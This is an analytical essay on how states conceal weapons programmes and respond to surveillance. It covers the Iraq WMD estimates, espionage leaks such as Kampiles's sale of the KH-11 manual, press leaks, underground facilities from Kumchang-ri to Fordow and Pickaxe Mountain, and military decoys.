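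Treating a lack of evidence as proof of successful hiding is a worse error, because it raises the estimated likelihood that a programme exists. Finding nothing justifies a higher estimate only if it is more likely when a programme exists than when it doesn't. Netting over an old shaft at Pokhran could have justified a higher estimate, but the netting itself would have been the evidence.

### Was the suspicion reasonable?

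Defenders of the agencies argue that no one could reasonably have concluded that Saddam Hussein had no such weapons. He had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and obstructed them for years, and other countries' services also thought he was still armed. The WMD Commission agreed in part. It considered the suspicion a reasonable starting point and did not blame the agencies for missing what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew. Even Iraqi generals believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, though they knew nothing about it, so a well-placed spy might have confirmed the mistake.

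Iraq's history of deception cannot explain why the estimate changed in 2002, because that history was much the same in October as in January, when the agencies were still describing a smaller stockpile and no confirmed production. The agencies had earlier made more careful judgements with the same history in mind. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) finds that before 2002 they were generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes, though they overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. Foreign services' agreement with the estimate is also weak support for it, since the services shared some of their reporting. Nearly all the American evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who was controlled by a foreign service and had made it up.

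The defence also gives too little weight to the searches after 1991. The IAEA (1997) reported that inspectors were repeatedly visiting sites that had the equipment for banned work, even where they had no sign of any. Such searches should have lowered the estimate, at least for nuclear weapons. The inspections stopped in 1998, which was a good reason for suspicion to grow again, but they resumed in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

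The October 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons. Two months later, the CIA reported that the agencies had "low confidence" in their ability to monitor Iraq's chemical programme, because Iraq was so good at denial and deception. The agencies could have said that they had little recent evidence either way and still said they suspected Iraq of keeping some weapons.

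## Leaked surveillance capabilities and the response to them

A government that hides things well usually has some idea of who is looking and with what. India learned part of this from one photograph that an American ambassador showed its officials. Other governments and groups have learned far more from spies who sold descriptions of whole collection systems and from secrets published in the press. The damage a leak does depends on whether the target already knew the secret and whether it would have changed its behaviour anyway, and outsiders can seldom determine both.

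### Boyce, Lee and the missile signals

Christopher Boyce was a young clerk in a secure communications room at TRW, a Californian company that worked on satellites for the CIA. From 1975 until January 1977, his friend Andrew Daulton Lee, a drug dealer, sold Soviet officers in Mexico City documents that Boyce had stolen. The documents included details of Rhyolite, a series of eavesdropping satellites that could pick up telemetry from Soviet missile tests. American courts sentenced Boyce to 40 years in prison and Lee to life.

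Soviet engineers encrypted more of their telemetry in the late 1970s, which led to the dispute over SALT II. The stolen papers may have prompted the change if Moscow had not already realised that distant satellites could receive these signals. But the Soviets also knew that American ground stations in Iran and elsewhere were monitoring the same tests, and the arms talks had shown them how much Washington valued the data, so the timing alone does not establish whether the papers were the cause.

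In 1982 and 1983, a team from three American intelligence agencies studied what this case, along with those of Kampiles and the British spy Geoffrey Prime, meant for Soviet concealment. Officials came to believe that the Soviets understood the ordinary top-secret systems well, and they used this to argue for new systems that fewer people would know about. This is evidence of what the Soviets knew, but it does not show that Boyce and Lee caused any particular missile designer to add encryption.

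### The satellite that looked harmless

The United States launched the first KH-11 in December 1976. Earlier photographic satellites had dropped their film to earth in capsules, but the KH-11 took digital pictures and sent them down through relay satellites almost immediately. It also flew about 240 kilometres higher than HEXAGON.

In *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week’s Decision to Sit on One*, Covault (2016) recalls working out most of this by early 1977, when he was a reporter for Aviation Week. He took his theory to General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who confirmed it and asked the magazine not to print it. Jones said intercepted conversations showed that the Soviets thought the KH-11 was an advanced weather satellite. Soviet crews were leaving silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered as it passed, and the Americans were seeing details of the warheads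 for the first time.

The Soviets could track the KH-11 satellite but could easily have misclassified it. Their trackers had told HEXAGON and GAMBIT apart by their orbits, but the KH-11 was in an unfamiliar orbit and dropped no film. If they did misclassify it, the Soviet warning system gave crews false assurance that they could safely work in the open.

William Kampiles, who had worked for eight months as a junior watch officer at CIA headquarters, then sold the manual to the Soviets. *United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, sets out the evidence. Kampiles handed the first section to a Soviet military attaché in Athens on 23 February 1978 and the rest on 2 March, and received $3,000. The CIA began to suspect him only after he wrote to a former colleague about his meetings with the attaché, which he presented as a chance to become a double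 agent. His confession in August, after he failed two polygraph tests, confirmed the loss more than five months after the Soviets had obtained the manual. He received a 40-year prison sentence.

That November, *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) reported in the Washington Post that the Soviets had "misclassified" the KH-11 as non-photographic. Since getting the manual, they had been moving some weapons out of the satellite's view at certain points on its path. The Soviets therefore took less than nine months to adapt. Unnamed American officials told Wilson that many specialists blamed the manual, but that they could not be sure it was the only reason.

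The officials also disagreed about how much the leak mattered. Intelligence officers called it a disaster, while the Carter administration thought it could still monitor arms treaties. Both views make sense because the Soviets could hide a Backfire bomber or an SS-20 on its mobile launcher, but not a missile silo or a submarine under construction. They could also close the silo's doors, so the Americans could still count silos, as the treaties required, but might no longer see inside them.

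### What the records can confirm

The court records are good evidence that Kampiles sold the manual, but the judges did not have to decide what the Soviets had believed beforehand. *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage* (Zimmer, 1978) reports that CIA officials testified that losing the manual threatened American security, but this testimony does not show whether the Soviets had misread the satellite either. A U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980) article that the CIA kept in its files concluded that nobody outside the two countries' intelligence services could judge the claim. It also raised the possibility that the manual was an American plant, which the Soviets could probably check with their own sensors. The trial judge had refused to give reporters even a censored copy, so the American public knew less about the satellite than the Soviets did.

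The claim about the weather satellite therefore rests on what American officials told journalists. Jones had a motive to exaggerate because he wanted to keep a story out of print. Covault published their conversation 39 years later and misdated the sale to the summer of 1978. But he places Jones's remark about a year before the sale, so Jones cannot have invented it to make Kampiles look worse. Wilson's report, written at the time, agrees with the remark. The claim is plausible, but the two accounts may not be independent, since Wilson's sources may have relied on the same intercepts.

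It is less certain that Kampiles alone corrected the mistake. NZPA-Reuter's *Secret satellite manuals missing* reported that the government had lost track of 13 copies of the manual. The Soviets might also have worked it out themselves, as Covault and a colleague had done with tips and a calculator.

After the arrest, Aviation Week decided to publish. Admiral Daniel Murphy, a White House security official, objected that the manual might not have circulated widely within the Soviet military. Covault answered that the Soviets had it and could work out the rest. Murphy's objection had some merit, because missile crews would not know to close their doors if the manual stayed locked in a safe in Moscow. However, the Soviet warning system could quickly alert them, because the trackers only had to add one satellite to their list of those carrying cameras.

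### The cable in the Sea of Okhotsk

In the 1970s, American submarines placed a recording device on a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Pacific coast. The Soviets used the cable partly because foreigners could not intercept its traffic by radio. Hackler writes in *The Press and National Security Secrets* that such devices could not transmit what they recorded, so submarines had to return and send out divers to change the tapes.

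Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency (NSA) analyst with money troubles, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in January 1980 and told Soviet officers about the tap. In 1981 the Americans discovered that the tap was missing. They identified Pelton only in 1985, with the help of a Soviet defector, and a jury convicted him in 1986.

The evidence that the leak caused the response is stronger here than in the satellite cases. The device was silent and lay on a remote stretch of seabed, and the Soviets removed it within about two years of learning of it. A cable repair crew could have found it by accident, but Pelton's information is a much more likely explanation. The Soviets could also have left the tap in place and sent false messages over the cable, but there is no public evidence that they did.

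Hackler blames a 1975 New York Times story for ending an earlier undersea operation. The Okhotsk tap lasted about six years after that story, which suggests that a general account of submarine spying was of little use to the Soviets. To remove the tap, they needed to know which cable it was on and roughly where.

### Bin Laden's telephone

The best-known example of a damaging press leak is probably wrong. On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles hit Osama bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan. The next day, the Washington Times mentioned that he communicated by computer and satellite phone. The 9/11 Commission later blamed the newspaper for the loss of intelligence from his calls. Truthdig's *Bush on Bin Laden’s Satellite Phone* quotes President George W. Bush telling reporters in December 2005 that a leak had made bin Laden change how he communicated.

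The newspaper had revealed very little. *Bin Laden satphones*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, points out that the remark came in the 22nd paragraph and did not mention that anyone could track or overhear the phone. Time magazine had already mentioned the phone in 1996. According to Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, Time's information came from the Taliban, and the next report's came from bin Laden himself. Kessler called the story of the leak an apparent "urban myth".

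Two former White House officials first made the accusation in a book, then the commission and the president repeated it, so the sources seemed to confirm one another. Daniel Benjamin, one of the officials, told WNYC Studios that he had relied on two or three sources, including his co-author's identical recollection. Within days of Bush's remarks, The Washington Times (2005) reported that the White House itself now called the commission's accusation against the paper "absolutely wrong", but another White House revived the accusation thirteen years later, according to Bergen (2018).

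Bin Laden may still have given up the phone in 1998. Dawn, citing Newsweek, reported that investigators had its billing records for 1996 to 1998 and were using them to trace al-Qaeda cells. But the missile strikes on 20 August gave him a much stronger reason to worry about being found than a sentence in an American newspaper did. In Ronald Kessler's (2018) version, CIA officials instead blame a Washington Post story published three days before the strikes. If officials cannot agree on which newspaper revealed the secret, they probably have no direct evidence of what bin Laden read.

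The phone turned up again after the battle of Tora Bora in late 2001. CBS News reported that a bodyguard known for engineering bin Laden's escape had it when he was captured. He had reportedly used it to draw the Americans away. If so, al-Qaeda had gone from denying the Americans the signal to deceiving them with it.

### Snowden and the Discord leak

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a very large set of secret documents. The documents described the agency's bulk collection of telephone records, its access to data held by internet companies, and its tapping of the links between data centers within Google's and Yahoo's networks.

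The companies' response is the easiest to trace. Google had already planned to encrypt its links but sped up the work after the first stories. Yahoo finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014. The companies said publicly what they were doing and why, so there is little doubt that the disclosures hastened the change. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the NSA estimated that Snowden had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years.

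The effect on terrorist groups is harder to establish. In 2014 the company Recorded Future noted that jihadist groups had released several new encryption programs within months of the first stories. Flashpoint, another company, examined such groups' use of encryption over a longer period and found no significant change. They had been distributing their own encryption software for years before Snowden, so a new program in 2013 may have been an update they would have released anyway.

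The Discord leak was smaller. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with a small group on Discord, a chat service. The documents spread to larger sites in the spring of 2023, and the FBI arrested him that April. Many described the war in Ukraine, and some showed that the United States was reading communications inside the Russian military. Officials feared that Russia would work out which channels to close. There is no good public evidence that it did. Russia may not have reacted, or the only people who noticed a channel going quiet may have kept it secret. Ukraine reportedly changed some of its own plans.

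### Bruce's argument

James Bruce, a former CIA officer, argues in RAND's *Media Leaks Hinder Intelligence Gathering* (2007) that foreign services and terrorists read the American press closely to learn how the agencies collect information, then develop denial and deception to defeat that collection. He says a journalist can therefore unintentionally do as much harm as a spy, and may do more, because every adversary can read the story. He counts hundreds of harmful leaks about the CIA in ten years and hundreds more about the NSA. He writes that nobody can measure the damage from each leak, but specialists consider the total significant. Agencies can recover some of what they lose, though sometimes only partly and at great cost.

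Bruce concedes that harm is hard to prove because most of the evidence is secret. Some of it has since leaked, including NSA's *Media Leaks* (2003), an internal article from Snowden's collection that lists press stories with the agency's assessment of the damage. According to the article, al-Qaeda "immediately" tightened its security and began using deceptive tactics after CBS reported in September 2002 that the NSA had intercepted a call from one of bin Laden's operatives. This is the pattern Bruce describes, and the timing supports him at least in this case.

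Other entries are much weaker. The Washington Times reported in October 2000 that the NSA was tracking suspects in the bombing of the warship USS Cole. The targets became more careful at first, but the source did not go silent until December 2001, 14 months later. By then the United States had invaded Afghanistan, which would have disrupted many telephone calls. Sources also go silent without a war. If a source had a 3 percent chance each month of going silent for reasons unrelated to the press (an invented figure), it would have a 35 percent chance of doing so within 14 months (1 − 0.97¹⁴). A loss that long after a story is therefore weak evidence that the story caused it. In another entry, the NSA lost access to Iranian intelligence communications shortly before a website reported that the agency could no longer collect information in Iran. Iran may have learned from the story that it was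 safe, but the story cannot have caused the loss.

After the Snowden disclosures, Bruce hypothesized in *Is the Classified Information Paradigm Beyond Repair* (2014) that leaks had appreciably weakened collection against the hardest targets. He admitted that nobody was close to understanding the scale of the problem, but expected it to look worse if they did. He may be right, but the lack of evidence does not support that expectation.

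### Officials leak too

The agencies' complaints would be more convincing if the government treated all disclosures alike. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, finds that the government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and trials risk exposing more secrets. Pozen argues that senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Much of what people call leaking consists of what he calls "pleaks", disclosures that fall between an unauthorised leak and an official plant.

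President Carter publicly acknowledged American photographic satellites on 1 October 1978, five weeks before Kampiles's trial began. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, shows that the aim was to convince the public that Washington could verify arms agreements. The acknowledgment probably did little harm, since the Soviets had known about such satellites for years. A 2007 leak did more harm. According to the Reporters Committee's *Bin Laden Tape Was Leaked by Administration* (2007), the Bush administration leaked a bin Laden video that a private intelligence group had supplied in confidence. The group's founder said that techniques it had spent years developing were now "ineffective and worthless".

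Congress has tried to distinguish approved disclosures from leaks by requiring officials to report the disclosures they authorise. The resulting report was classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Report on Disclosures to the Media is Classified*.

This doesn't refute Bruce, because a target can learn as much from an official's boast as from a whistleblower, but it does give outsiders reason to distrust the government's claims about which leaks are harmful. The better objection is that targets also respond to many other things, including air strikes, arrests and cheaper encryption. Bruce is right that targets adapt when they learn how they are being watched, and the tap Pelton revealed is a clear case. It is much less certain that leaks have steadily weakened American collection as a whole, since the agencies have also built new systems.

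### What a target can change quickly

The quickest responses to surveillance need only an order. A leader can stop using a telephone, and a missile crew can close a door before the next satellite pass. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran and killing its commanders, Iran's cybersecurity command banned officials and their bodyguards from using devices connected to public networks. It had learned from the strikes, not from a leak, that phones might be revealing people's locations.

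Responses that require new equipment take longer. Engineers have to design an encryption unit for a missile, fit it and wait for the next test, and Yahoo needed months to encrypt its own links. The slowest responses involve facilities whose size or position reveals them. The Soviets could not move their silos even when they knew exactly what the KH-11 could see. Iraq needed more than eight years after the raid on Osirak to begin installing production machines for another route to the bomb.

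A quick change can also create a new weakness. In February 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told its fighters to get rid of their mobile phones because Israel was using them for surveillance. The group then relied more on pagers, and that September Israel detonated thousands that it had secretly packed with explosives. Bin Laden switched to couriers, and in 2010 the CIA followed one of them to a large house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. American officials valued the house at about a million dollars, yet it had no telephone or internet connection, which made the analysts more suspicious.

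## Underground facilities from the Cold War to Iran

Bin Laden's house attracted attention because it was so cut off, and a state that puts a secret plant inside a mountain takes a similar risk. The rock hides what happens inside, but a new road leading to a tunnel entrance makes analysts curious.

Unredacted (2012), the National Security Archive's blog, traces the problem of underground facilities to the tunnels at Nordhausen, where Germany built V-2 rockets in the Second World War. Governments dug command posts and missile shelters throughout the Cold War, and the bombing of Iraq in 1991 persuaded more of them to build underground. The US National Academies cite a Defense Intelligence Agency count of about 10,000 hardened or deeply buried sites in the territory of potential adversaries. Many of the command posts and missile tunnels are 100 to 400 metres deep.

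### What the rock hides and what it does not

Burying a plant hides its layout, its equipment and what it makes, but cannot hide everything that has to go in and out. Workers need at least one entrance, or portal, and a road to reach it. The plant also needs electricity, fans to supply air, a way to get rid of heat and, often, water.

During excavation, the biggest signature is usually the rock removed. A tunnel one kilometre long with a cross-section of 30 square metres, roughly six metres wide and five high, produces 30,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock expands by about half when broken, so the spoil comes to about 45,000 cubic metres, or 3,000 loads for a truck that carries 15. Over a year of 300 working days, that is ten loads a day. A heap five metres deep would cover 9,000 square metres, more than a football pitch.

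Analysts can work backwards from a heap to estimate a tunnel's volume, but only roughly. If the rock expanded by 30 percent rather than 50, the same heap would mean almost 35,000 cubic metres of tunnel, and at 70 percent it would mean about 26,000. The crew may also have used some of the rock in roads or tipped it into a ravine. Even an exact volume would not reveal the tunnel's shape. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) points out that tunnels running down, up or straight ahead all produce the same amount of spoil.

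Once the digging stops, analysts must rely on smaller signs, and how much they can learn from these depends on what the plant does. A reactor releases so much heat that it needs a river, a lake or cooling towers. A few thousand gas centrifuges use little power, far less than the magnets Iraq installed at Tarmiya. A data center in a tunnel would be closer to the reactor in the heat it releases. Surface buildings can also help identify a site. Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) describes how American photo analysts identified a wartime command post under a mountain west of Beijing in 1984, partly from its support buildings and its closeness to the capital.

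### Measuring through the ground

In 1999 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the instruments that might show what is inside a buried site. It found that none could do so alone and that most of the useful ones had to be very close to the site (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999, *Characterization of Underground Facilities*).

Radar satellites can detect the ground sinking above a tunnel. Digging slightly loosens the soil overhead, and the surface settles over months. If a satellite images the place twice from the same position, the second echo has slightly farther to travel from the sunken ground and arrives out of step with the first. Comparing the two images reveals movements of about a centimetre. Above a tunnel 13 metres down in English clay, the ground sank 2.2 centimetres in 23 days and 8 centimetres in 504 days, which radar could easily detect. The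 method suits shallow tunnels in soil but would not work for a hall under 100 metres of granite.

Thermal cameras can pick out warm air leaving a vent, and the rising air also makes the scene behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that someone with a small telescope could easily see the shimmer from three kilometres away, but only from near ground level, with distant scenery behind the vent. From above, the ground is too close behind the hot air for the shimmer to show.

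Seismic sensors can pick up pumps, generators and drilling, and can locate a machine if at least three of them record it. To capture the machine's higher frequencies, they have to be within about 200 to 600 metres of it in solid rock, or 20 to 60 metres in soil, so someone would have to plant them near the site without being caught. Aircraft carrying magnetic sensors can trace power cables up to 100 metres underground. Such a flight might have exposed the buried line to Tarmiya, although Iraq would probably have objected to it.

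Gravity is very slightly weaker over a hollow. By Happer and colleagues' formula, an instrument of the time could detect a long tunnel up to 29 times its radius away. The 30-square-metre tunnel has a radius of about three metres if it is round, so it could be detected from roughly 90 metres. At a depth of 100 metres, the tunnel would be out of range even for an instrument on the ground directly above, at least in rock of the density they assumed.

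South Korea and the United States had hundreds of people, drilling rigs and access to the ground on the southern side when they searched for North Korean tunnels under the inter-Korean border. They still found only four between 1974 and 1990, mainly through defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. Defectors suggested that North Korea had finished about a dozen by the end of the 1970s. The North Koreans had covered the noise of blasting with artillery practice.

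Methods have improved since then, but perhaps not enough. *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent* (Champion, Dahlke and colleagues) describes an American project to estimate a site's size by combining seismic data, maps of the surface before and after digging, and internet traffic routes. *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, still describes detection as dependent on random tips and human informants.

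### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze its plutonium programme. American analysts were already suspicious of tunnels at Kumchang-ri, in the north-west of the country. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, and analysts later learned that the army unit digging them had also built the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The dams and pipes looked suitable for cooling a reactor.

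FAS's *Kumchangni* puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a large reactor. That is more than 13 of the one-kilometre tunnels described above, or 40,000 truckloads. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would be producing plutonium within a few years.

Not everyone accepted this. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones argued from his many visits as a former State Department official that North Korea put many kinds of things underground, and that Washington should ask to look inside before drawing conclusions. North Korea first said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for a visit. It dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States agreed to a pilot farming project. The Arms Control Association notes that Washington insisted its continuing food aid was purely humanitarian, but NTI presents the food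 as given in exchange for access.

Fourteen Americans visited in May 1999 and spent two days walking through the tunnels at their own pace, measuring and filming. The State Department's account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes a large, nearly complete excavation with mostly bare rock walls and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The team concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a Yongbyon-type plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium. A second team found no change in May 2000.

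North Korea had months to prepare for the first visit, so it could have removed incriminating machines. But a reactor or its foundations would have left traces in the rock, and the walls had never been finished. It is harder to rule out that North Korea had planned to put something nuclear there and changed its mind. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), a State Department spokesman said that work had not yet reached the stage where equipment would be expected. The team also thought that North Korea could adapt the tunnels for a nuclear plant with substantial changes.

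The photographs had accurately shown the tunnels, the dams and the amount of digging, but analysts had wrongly treated the size of the excavation as evidence of what it would hold.

### Counting China's warheads by the kilometre

A similar argument broke out over China in 2011. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, had spent three years with his students collecting Chinese news reports, military documents and television footage about tunnels belonging to China's missile forces. Chinese media had described a network of some 5,000 kilometres, known as the "Underground Great Wall". Karber suggested that it might conceal as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, while most outside estimates were between about 200 and 400.

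Critics, including Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the figure of 3,000 to old and unreliable publications. They also pointed out that the number of warheads was limited by how much nuclear material China had made. Outside estimates at the time put its weapons plutonium at roughly two tonnes, enough for about 330 to 500 warheads at four to six kilograms each. Karber replied that he was asking a question rather than giving an estimate, and that analysts had paid too little attention to the tunnels.

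He had a point about the tunnels, and the US Congress ordered a military study of them. But tunnel length is a very poor guide to the number of warheads. An army that wants its missiles to survive an attack has good reason to dig far more tunnel than it needs for storage, so that an attacker cannot tell which part the launchers are in. China has since expanded its arsenal considerably, to more than 600 warheads by the Pentagon's count, but this later growth does not support an estimate of what it had in 2011.

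### A reactor disguised as a warehouse

Syria hid a reactor above ground at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the country's eastern desert. Construction began in about 2001, and American officials later identified the reactor as a copy of North Korea's at Yongbyon. The Yongbyon reactor has a distinctive outline, so the builders surrounded theirs with plain outer walls and a flat roof to make it look like a large warehouse. They piped cooling water underground from the river. The site had no obvious guard posts, air defences or heavy power lines, and a small valley hid it from view on the ground.

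American analysts noticed the building by about 2006 but could not tell what it was. Israel found out in the spring of 2007 from photographs taken inside, which showed the reactor vessel and the openings for its control rods. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September, apparently before the reactor started operating. Syria then cleared the wreckage and built another building on the site. But IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium there in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

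The disguise therefore lasted five or six years and failed because of a human source or stolen pictures, not a satellite. Leaving out air defences helped to keep the reactor secret but made it easy to bomb. Because American analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium, they had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, and President George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb it.

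### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. American intelligence reportedly already knew about the site. The builders had dug two huge halls from the surface and were going to cover them with concrete and earth. Outside analysts bought satellite images taken before the halls were completely covered, saw their outlines, and concluded that Iran meant to enrich uranium there. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

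Iran put its next plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain at a military base near Qom. The IAEA later found from old satellite pictures that work at the site had begun between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. American, British and French intelligence followed it in secret for several years. Officials said afterwards that, because tunnels can have many uses, they had waited until the work was far enough along to be clearly meant for centrifuges.

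On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant, apparently because it had realised that the plant had been discovered. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the site, which was inside a mountain at Fordow. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Inspectors visited that October and regularly afterwards, so the plant was no longer secret, though the mountain still protected it from attack.

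### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined on 22 June. The largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, weighs about 13.6 tonnes and can reportedly penetrate 60 metres of ground before exploding. Fordow was at least 80 metres underground. According to Bermudez, the Americans dropped 12 of the bombs there in pairs, above a ventilation shaft that led to the centrifuge hall, and the second bomb of each pair fell into the hole made by the first. Bermudez takes this precision as a sign that the attackers knew the interior well and perhaps had the plans.

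The plant needed a ventilation shaft to supply air for its workers and machines, and that shaft could carry the blast inside. At Isfahan, where Iran is thought to store much of its enriched uranium in tunnels, the United States fired cruise missiles at the entrances rather than trying to reach the halls.

Iran has sealed entrances as well. Satellites photographed soil in Fordow's tunnel mouths shortly before the American raid, and by early February 2026 earth completely covered at least two of the entrances at Isfahan. A new war began on 28 February, and *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports further strikes on nuclear sites during it. That June, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels around its uranium and laying mines at the access points.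 American intelligence sources thought this might let Iran claim it could not reach the material.

Plugging an entrance with earth makes a raid or an inspection harder. But it also makes removal of the uranium easier to detect, because anyone who wants to bring it out has to dig, and digging is visible in satellite images. This is true only as long as satellite coverage continues and every entrance is known.

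### Pickaxe Mountain and the new site at Behjatabad

After a sabotage attack at Natanz in 2020, Iran said it would build a new hall for assembling centrifuges in the mountains nearby. The site is known abroad as Pickaxe Mountain. Neither Israel nor the United States bombed it in June 2025, and work there then sped up. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared images from 30 June and 30 September and found that Iran had built a wall around the whole site and was extending tunnel entrances and covering them with sand and gravel.

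In July 2026, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported activity there while Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow showed little movement. Bermudez examined six years of radar and optical images and found more road traffic in 2026 than in any earlier year. Work continued at a high rate even after 17 June, when Iran agreed in a memorandum with the United States to keep its nuclear programme as it was.

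CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) mentions a reported Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. Bermudez could neither confirm nor refute the claim, but he doubts that Iran was enriching uranium at a site still under construction. Some outside estimates put the halls 80 to 100 metres down, but they are based on the volume of spoil, which Bermudez says cannot show depth.

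President Trump threatened in July to strike the mountain but apparently did not. On 26 November he said he would "definitely" hit it if attacks resumed, although the United States had not recently seen any real activity there, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). The latest images in the CSIS study date from 9 August, so the work may have slowed since then.

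Iran began building another underground facility near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan, in December 2025 or January 2026, and outside analysts noticed within a year. *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) shows how much they could learn from commercial images. Iran planned five entrances. Crews first dug on the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months. The spoil from the abandoned tunnels was red, while that from the later ones was grey and gold, which suggests that the first crews hit unsuitable rock.

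Lair estimated the depth from terrain maps. If a tunnel runs level, the rock above it is as thick as the difference in height between the entrance and the ground overhead. This gives depths of about 150 metres for some of the tunnels and 200 or more if they turn towards the middle of the mountain, much deeper than Fordow. The method avoids the trouble with spoil, but it still requires guessing where the tunnels go.

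Lair's best guess is that the site is a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of existing ones. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programmes, says a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out. Lair expects the surface buildings to provide better evidence, since missile bases need garages and halls for checking missiles. The pictures are compatible with both views until Iran builds these or finishes the site without them.

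### What the IAEA can account for

The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran's uranium stock included more than 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March 2026 that it believed a significant amount of this was in the Isfahan tunnels. But inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites, so they cannot confirm how much is left or where it is.

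On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which arranged to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels. Iran has also kept the agency out of Pickaxe Mountain, where it says no nuclear work is going on.

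The uranium is harder to monitor by satellite than the buildings. Iran stores it as a compound in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank. A few trucks could carry the whole stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and, as with Iraq's tankers, satellite images seldom show what a truck is carrying.

### Is a mountain the best place to hide something?

Those who favour burying facilities can point to Pickaxe Mountain. After six years of photographs, outsiders can describe its walls, roads and entrances in detail but do not know what is inside. The rock also protects the site even after discovery, which the plain walls at al-Kibar could not do.

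Burial is a poor way to keep a site's existence secret. Digging takes years and leaves heaps of rock, and the entrances cannot be moved once they are found. American and European agencies watched Fordow while Iran was still building it, and the Americans knew where to aim when they bombed it 16 years after its exposure. A state can change the ventilation design for its next site but cannot easily move the ventilation system at an existing one. Al-Kibar went unidentified for at least as long as Fordow seems to have, and Biopreparat's laboratories, housed in ordinary industrial buildings, stayed hidden much longer. This comparison leaves out any buried plants that nobody has found.

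A state that fears discovery more than bombing is therefore probably better off with an ordinary building, if its work needs little heat, power or space. A state that expects to be bombed anyway has more reason to dig. It can also make a buried site less conspicuous by digging many others. Iran has so many underground missile bases that Lair first guessed that Behjatabad was another. If the site turned out to be a nuclear plant, those bases would have done the most to hide its purpose.

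## Decoys from the 1991 Gulf War to Ukraine

Digging many underground sites to confuse an observer is expensive. Armies can get a similar effect more cheaply with decoys, objects meant to register on a sensor as something valuable. A decoy has to reproduce only what the sensor measures, and it has to cost much less than the weapon the enemy uses on it or the object it protects.

### Matching the sensor

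An optical camera records shape, colour and shadow, so a plywood or inflatable tank can look real in a photograph taken from far enough away. Even an aircraft painted on a runway can pass for a real one, although it casts no shadow and looks flat when photographed at an angle.

Thermal cameras are harder to fool. A real tank's forty tonnes of steel cool slowly after sunset, while an inflatable tank cools within minutes and fades from the image. Builders can put a heater inside the decoy, but it needs power and has to warm the right places, such as where the engine and exhaust would be.

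A radar decoy can be as simple as a corner reflector, which is three metal plates meeting at right angles. Engineers measure the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, in square metres. For a reflector with triangular plates, it is at most 4πa⁴/3λ², where a is the length of the inner edges and λ is the radar's wavelength. With 30-centimetre edges and a 3-centimetre wavelength, this comes to about 38 square metres, far more than the area of the metal. Doubling the edge length makes the echo 16 times stronger.

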